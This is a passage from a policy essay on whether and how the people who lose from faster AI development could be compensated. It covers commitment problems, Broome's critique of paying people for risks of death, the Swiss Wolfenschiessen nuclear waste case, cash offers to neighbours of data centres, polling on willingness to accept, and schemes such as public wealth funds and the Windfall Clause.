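Faster AI could create this kind of uncertainty about jobs. An accountant may not know whether the next models will do the accountant's work or make it more valuable. Suppose the 60 uncertain voters in the example are office workers and the amounts are in thousands of dollars. Promising just over $500 to each worker who loses would give all 60 a reason to vote yes. It would cost about $20,000, compared with $120,000 for full compensation. The 40 workers who lost would each still be almost $2,500 worse off, but none of them would have known when they voted that they would be among the losers.

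Such an offer could be popular. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, cites research that found workers at risk from automation tended to support compensation, but not necessarily social investment such as spending on training.

Uncertainty may protect the present pace of AI less than it protected tariffs. Developers keep releasing models without a vote, so workers learn how AI affects their jobs even if a proposal to go faster fails. Mistakes are also harder to reverse than a tariff cut, because a government can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

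### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winners may not keep a promise of compensation. Once the office workers learn whether they gain or lose, the 60 of 100 voters who are better off no longer need the votes of the other 40 and can vote to cancel the payments. Office workers who foresaw this would vote no at the start.

The economist Daron Acemoglu discussed the general problem in a 2003 paper, "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" If Coase's argument worked in politics, rulers and citizens would agree on the policy with the greatest total benefit and then divide the gains. Acemoglu argued that they often fail to do so because those in power can't commit to keeping their promises. People can take a company to court for breaking a contract, but the state controls the courts and the police. *The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory test of this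 idea, in which groups did better when players had more ways to make commitments.

In the 100-person example, the opponents would have some protection because they would still be a majority. If the supporters broke their promise, the opponents could vote to tax them. But once the supporters had paid for the chips and data centres, the opponents could also vote to take more than the agreed amount, perhaps all $96,000. Supporters who expected this might not invest.

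The opponents' protection would weaken if AI made their votes or their work less important. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need their labour. A government that got most of its revenue from AI might respond to them less, as some governments that depend on oil revenue do. The paper therefore recommends that governments start taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before this happens. It overstates the comparison by saying that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but even a rich state may ignore people it doesn't depend on.

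*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) draws on earlier work by Acemoglu and James Robinson to describe a similar problem. An elite shares just enough wealth to prevent a revolt. Because the danger of revolt passes, nobody believes a promise to go on sharing unless institutions make it hard to break. Such institutions include the right to vote, social rights in a constitution, and benefits that rise automatically in a recession.

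### Payment in advance, shares and funds

If the supporters pay before the faster pace begins, the opponents don't have to trust them. But the supporters won't have received their gains yet, so they would have to borrow or sell assets. The opponents might also take the money and then vote for a slowdown a year later. To discourage this, a third party could hold the money and release it in instalments while the faster pace continues.

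Another option is to give the opponents shares in AI companies. If the whole $96,000 gain took the form of company profits, they would need two-thirds of it to cover their losses. They would receive dividends without winning a new vote each year, and courts would treat the shares as their property. But shares are poor insurance, because AI could take someone's job in a year when the companies make no profit. The existing owners might also move profits into another company. And if part of the gain is a patient's cure, nobody can divide that part into shares.

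A constitutional fund could hold shares or tax revenue and pay citizens from it, under rules that an ordinary majority couldn't change. In the example with the office workers, the 60 winners could cancel the payments by a simple majority. If repeal needed two-thirds of the vote, the 40 losers could block it. The drawback is that legislators would have to write the rules before they knew how large AI's gains and losses would be, and later mistakes would be hard to fix. The rules would also depend on judges and officials who were willing to enforce them. (The next section looks at compensation schemes that governments and companies have actually proposed or tried.)

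### Losses that money can't repair

Compensation that replaces lost wages may not replace the status that came with a job. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that generous welfare did little to reduce the political backlash against earlier technological change, and gives loss of status as a possible reason. Its survey doesn't test that explanation directly, and the workers who cared most about status were less inclined than other groups to expect AI to harm their country's political system. A worker who minds losing status may still accept compensation, but would want more than the lost pay.

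The compensation test sets the cost of a loss at the amount of money needed to compensate the loser. No payment can make up for death, because a dead person can't spend it. In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) shows that the test therefore gives a death an infinite cost, at least when the person can't leave the money to anyone. The test would then reject a project that relieved great suffering for millions of people but killed one, which Broome thinks can't be right.

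Economists usually avoid the problem by compensating people for the risk beforehand. Suppose a faster pace would expose each of 1,000 people to a separate 1% risk of death. By the earlier estimates, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would accept this for roughly $2,500 a year. The supporters could pay everyone that amount, and all 1,000 might agree. About ten of them would then die, having been compensated only for the risk.

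Broome argues that this method exploits people's ignorance. He gives several examples:

- A computer has worked out who will die and sealed the names in a box. If officials open the box, the people named will refuse any sum and the project will fail. If the box stays shut, everyone will accept a modest payment and the same people will die.
- One project would kill a person whose name is known, and another would kill a thousand people whose names are not. The method prefers the second project.
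- People may treat a risk of one in ten million as no risk at all. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random without counting any cost.

Broome argues that the compensation test can't be used to judge projects that cause a death, not that every such project is wrong. He compares the test to one that allows payment only in roses. No number of roses would make up for a major loss, but that wouldn't make the loss infinitely bad.

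### Replies to Broome

In *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, Linnerooth (1982) defends paying people in advance for small risks but not for large ones. A dollar is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. With a 99% chance of survival, it keeps nearly all its value, so the payment a person asks for is a reasonable guide to how bad the risk is for them. With a 50% chance, it loses about half its value, and the person will ask for much more money. Linnerooth notes that there is probably some risk short of certain death for which no payment is enough. A 15% risk was already too high for the frightened opponent described earlier.

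*The social disvalue of premature deaths* (Greaves 2014) explains how economists could avoid an infinite cost by adjusting the amount each person demands for how much a dollar matters to them. Someone about to die might demand an infinite amount, but only because money is useless to them. Greaves considers this adjustment sound in principle, but in practice it relies on surveys in which people often judge risks badly. Broome prefers to add up the wellbeing in the years of life that a person would lose. Either approach could help a government decide whether a faster pace was worth its risks, but neither would give frightened voters a reason to consent to it.

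The risk of human extinction is shared, unlike the separate risks in Broome's examples. If 1,000 people each face a separate 1% risk, some will almost certainly die while the others keep the money. If they share a single 1% risk of extinction, there is a 99% chance that they will all live to spend their payments and a 1% chance that they will all die. Paying people beforehand therefore seems less unfair when the risk is shared, because it doesn't leave a few people to die for everyone else's benefit. But the payments would have to reach everyone at risk, including people in other countries and children too young to agree to them.

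Compensation would also have to come early enough for people to enjoy it. Unlike compensation for a lost job, it could not be collected after an extinction. A law making developers liable for extinction would not deter them either, because no court would be left to enforce it. Shares that paid no dividends for decades would be poor compensation for someone who expected a catastrophe within ten years.

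If supporters need only a majority, they can avoid this difficulty by buying the 15 cheapest votes, which belong to the opponents who mind the faster pace least. The opponent who fears a 15% risk of death would be among the 49 who get nothing.

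## Compensation offers in practice

In theory, opponents will accept a faster pace if the payment is large enough. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested a similar assumption in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,100 people and the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository. Their results, published in 1997, are the best-known evidence that offering money can reduce acceptance.

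### A Swiss village and its nuclear waste

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept the repository, then asked again with the offer of a yearly payment to every resident. Acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the paper. In a second survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Raising the payment to as much as $8,700 a year made no difference.

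There are several possible explanations:

- Some people would have accepted the repository out of civic duty, and the payment turned a duty into a sale. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favoured this explanation, which economists call crowding-out.
- A generous payment may suggest that the repository is dangerous. But few residents said they saw it that way.
- People may refuse a first offer in the hope of a better one. But almost nobody who refused the first offer accepted the higher one.

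The same people answered both questions, so some may also have refused the money to avoid looking as if they could be bought.

The villagers responded differently to a real offer than to the survey's hypothetical ones. Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs* describes a 1994 agreement that promised the village 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years. That is about 1,700 francs a year per resident, roughly two-thirds of the smallest offer in the survey. The villagers approved the agreement, and according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, 63% voted to host the company that would build and run the repository.

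This case shows that a community can reject money in a survey and later accept a package that includes less money. The village had negotiated the package, and the money would go to the community as a whole, which may have made it seem less like a bribe. Nobody knows how the village would have voted without the payment, so the result doesn't prove that the payment won the vote.

The project still failed, because it also needed approval from the canton of Nidwalden. The canton's electricity company would have received free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year, or roughly 100 francs per resident, which was less per person than the village would have received. In 1995, 52.5% of the canton's voters said no. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2002, 57.5% voted against a more limited project, a test gallery, although the village was again in favour.

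Switzerland has since removed the cantons' veto and now describes the payments differently. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* presents them as voluntary, negotiated sums that recognise a region's contribution to a task for the whole of society. If crowding-out was the problem in 1993, this wording might help.

### Where payment seems to have helped

South Korea spent almost two decades looking for a place to put its nuclear waste. In 2003 the head of Buan county volunteered the county as the site without the council's support, and months of violent protest followed. In 2005 the government tried again, with a law that guaranteed the host 300 billion won (about $300 million), kept the most radioactive waste out of the site and required a local vote. Four places competed, and Gyeongju won with 89.5% in favour. Several things had changed since Buan, so the result can't be attributed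 to the money alone.

In Sweden, the municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn were competing to host a repository for spent nuclear fuel. In 2009 they agreed with the nuclear industry on a package worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to the municipality that was not chosen, so the money alone gave neither a good reason to agree to host.

Gyeongju and both Swedish municipalities already had nuclear power stations, so many residents depended on the industry and were used to its risks. They also had a real chance to refuse. These conditions are hard to reproduce for the pace of AI development, because it affects everyone and there is no small host community to pay. Paying everyone would either be very expensive or give each person very little.

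### Offers to the neighbours of data centres

The closest AI equivalent is a payment to people who live near a data centre. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) describes the largest offer per household. In June 2026 NorthPoint Development promised $10,000 to each of about 4,500 households in Hazle Township, where the median household income is about $60,000. The company would pay once it had approval for the first of up to 15 buildings. It also planned to spend $120 million on the police and other local services over 15 years, or almost $1,800 a year per household.

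Many residents called the money a bribe. Others said it was far too little to cover the likely fall in the value of their homes. On a $200,000 house, $10,000 would cover a fall of 5%. Ed Parks, who lives next to the site, accused the company of trying to "drive a wedge" between its immediate neighbours and people a couple of miles away. A flat payment can do this because someone who hardly notices the data centre gains almost the full $10,000, while someone beside it may lose much more. A developer who needs only a majority could win with the votes of people who live further away.

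Hazle has not held such a vote. The township had already rejected the project on zoning grounds, and NorthPoint was challenging that decision in court.

Digital Realty made a smaller offer in De Soto, Kansas. The city's planning commission approved its project in late September, while opponents were petitioning for a ban on data centres (Ledonne, 2026, *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto*). Within two weeks the company had offered every household up to $1,000 a year in property tax and utility credits. *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (CBS News, 2026) describes the offer as a bid for public support, but neighbours were unsure about it (Ledonne, 2026, *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households*).

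The credits would start in 2027, last ten years and cost $20 million, according to The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026). That is less than 0.3% of the campus's $7.5 billion cost. Digital Realty would also get back 80% of the new property tax from the campus, to cover some of its costs. In November the council postponed its decision because members wanted more time to study the agreement.

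There is no sign yet that such offers have reduced opposition across the country. Thubron reports in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* that the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre near their home rose from 42% to 71% in nine months. TechRadar reports that 75% of registered voters were opposed by August. But few communities have received an offer, so national polls would probably not detect a local effect.

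### How much money people say they want

In October 2026 a poll asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept to have a data centre nearby. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority would refuse any amount. Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000 and the mean was $146,000. The mean was much higher because some people wrote $999,999, the most the survey allowed.

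This is a direct measure of willingness to accept (WTA), but the $10,000 median excludes everyone who refused. If they are included, the median respondent would not accept any amount. Taken literally, these answers mean that no cash offer could win a vote among these people, unless some who refused the money would support the data centre without it.

A survey for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* suggests that support is easier to buy. It asked people who opposed a local data centre or had no opinion what payment would win their support. The median was again $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Far more people refused in Heatmap's survey, perhaps because it explicitly let them say that no amount was enough. Hypothetical money, like the compensation that Wolfenschiessen's residents rejected, is easier to turn down than real money. But Hazle's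 offer was real and matched the median in both surveys, and it still met strong resistance.

### Lower bills instead of cash

People respond better to offers that would prevent or repair a specific harm. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive of data centres if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened in another survey when companies promised to pay for related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

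Cygnal's *Abbott Data Center Plan Memo* (2026) reports a poll of 800 likely Texas voters. When offered only commitments from developers, voters split 46% to 45% on a nearby data centre. Adding jobs, school funding and relief on bills raised support to 55%, with 34% opposed. However, 75% wanted to slow down until protections existed.

These results may reflect persuasion more than compensation. When the Rainey Center told voters about community benefits, the share who became more supportive exceeded the share who became less supportive by 28 percentage points. A statement about how data centres recycle water, which offered voters nothing, produced a slightly larger gap of 31 points. Voters who became "more supportive" may also still be opposed.

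Some utilities say that data centres already help limit increases in customers' bills. Entergy told the Bossier Press-Tribune (2026) that revenue from Amazon and other large customers was paying for $300 million of grid improvements in Mississippi, and that bills would rise less through 2030 as a result. This kind of saving is hard for customers to notice because they never see the larger bill they would otherwise have received.

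A bill in the New York State Senate would make the benefit more visible. Communities that host data centres could choose between discounts on utility bills and home energy equipment, with priority for low- and moderate-income households. Those households may find a higher bill hardest to afford, but they don't necessarily live beside the data centre.

### Agreements that a court can enforce

Residents can also negotiate a contract before construction starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends legally binding agreements that cover local hiring, environmental monitoring and payments into a community fund. A bank can guarantee the payments with a letter of credit, so the community can collect the money without an expensive lawsuit if the developer fails to pay. The federation's *Before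 Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements that local governments and data centre developers have signed.

These contracts partly solve the commitment problem described earlier, but they have limits. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* warns that a city has to avoid terms that could let a developer claim the city had taken its property. If a local government can't sign such an agreement, another local group might be able to, and that group would then decide whose losses matter most.

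### Dividends and public wealth funds

Payments to neighbours compensate for noise and higher bills. Proposals to share AI's gains with everybody come closer to compensating people for a faster pace, and most of them resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

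In October 2026, President Trump urged companies to pay a "dividend" to communities near data centres. He said financial deals had made very unpopular data centres very popular, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). But he didn't name any such deal, and he gave no amount, timetable or rules on who would qualify, as EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) points out.

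Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a much larger scheme in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value, in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute both to every adult. Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that companies and land rose greatly in value. Congress has not enacted the scheme.

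Most of that money would come from outside the AI industry. If AI companies are worth $5 trillion, as in an earlier calculation, a 2.5% tax would raise $125 billion, or about $460 for each US adult. A tax on tokens or computing power would have to raise $270 billion a year to pay every US adult $1,000. In October 2025, Anthropic listed token taxes and national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies worth studying, mostly for cases where AI severely disrupts the economy.

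An equal dividend is also an inefficient way to compensate the losers. In the 100-person example, the supporters gain $96,000 in total from the faster pace. If the government taxed away that entire gain and shared it equally, everyone would get $960. Each of the 64 opponents would still be $40 worse off and could still vote no. The same money would more than cover the opponents' losses if it went only to them.

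### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world's total output. In their illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

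World output is about $115 trillion, so a company would owe nothing unless its profits exceeded $115 billion. If it earned $2.3 trillion (2% of world output), it would owe about $240 billion, roughly $29 for each person on Earth. The sum would be more useful if it went mainly to people who had lost their incomes, but the proposal left open how to distribute it.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. In 2019, OpenAI introduced a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring that left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. That stake may prove very valuable, but the change shows that a company can revise such a promise long before it has to pay.

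### Timing, security and reach

The table judges each scheme by when it pays, whether the payment is secure and whether it reaches the people who lose most.

| Scheme | Does it pay before the harm? | Can someone withdraw it? | Does it reach those who lose most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazle cash offer | Yes, if the first building wins approval | Not once residents have the money | Poorly, since near and distant households get the same |
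| De Soto credits | Partly, since they start in 2027 and last ten years | Depends on the final agreement | Poorly, since every household has the same limit |
| Community benefit agreement | It can, if the contract requires it | Not easily, especially with a letter of credit | Depends on who negotiates |
| Alaska-style dividend | No, it pays as revenue arrives | Yes, as Alaska's politicians have shown | No, everyone gets the same |
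| American Equity Fund | No, large payments depend on growth | Congress could end future payments, but people would keep shares they already had | No, every adult gets the same |
| Windfall Clause | No, it pays after enormous profits | A contract would make this harder, but the company would be very powerful | Undecided |

The schemes that pay early and are hard to withdraw are local, and they compensate people for the burdens of a building. The national and global schemes are better suited to compensating for lost wages, but they pay late and give no extra money to people who lose their jobs. None of these schemes would do much for someone who expects faster AI to cause a catastrophe.

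### Would payment change the pace people want?

No survey seems to have asked whether a dividend would make people accept faster AI development. The closest evidence is the Australian survey described earlier, in which half the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for very large benefits. People who turn down that offer are unlikely to accept $1,000 a year. But many of the 64% who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or prices, and a payment could matter more to them.

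The survey proposed earlier could test this by randomly assigning people to groups. One group would choose between two paces with no payment. Other groups would make the same choice with a yearly dividend of $500, $5,000 or $20,000 attached to the faster pace. Each person would answer only once, which avoids a weakness of the Swiss study. Another group could receive a guarantee of their present income if AI took their job. If the guarantee won more support than a dividend of the same total cost, it would suggest people want protection from a particular loss more than a share of the gains. If acceptance fell in every group that received an offer, crowding-out would be a problem for AI too.
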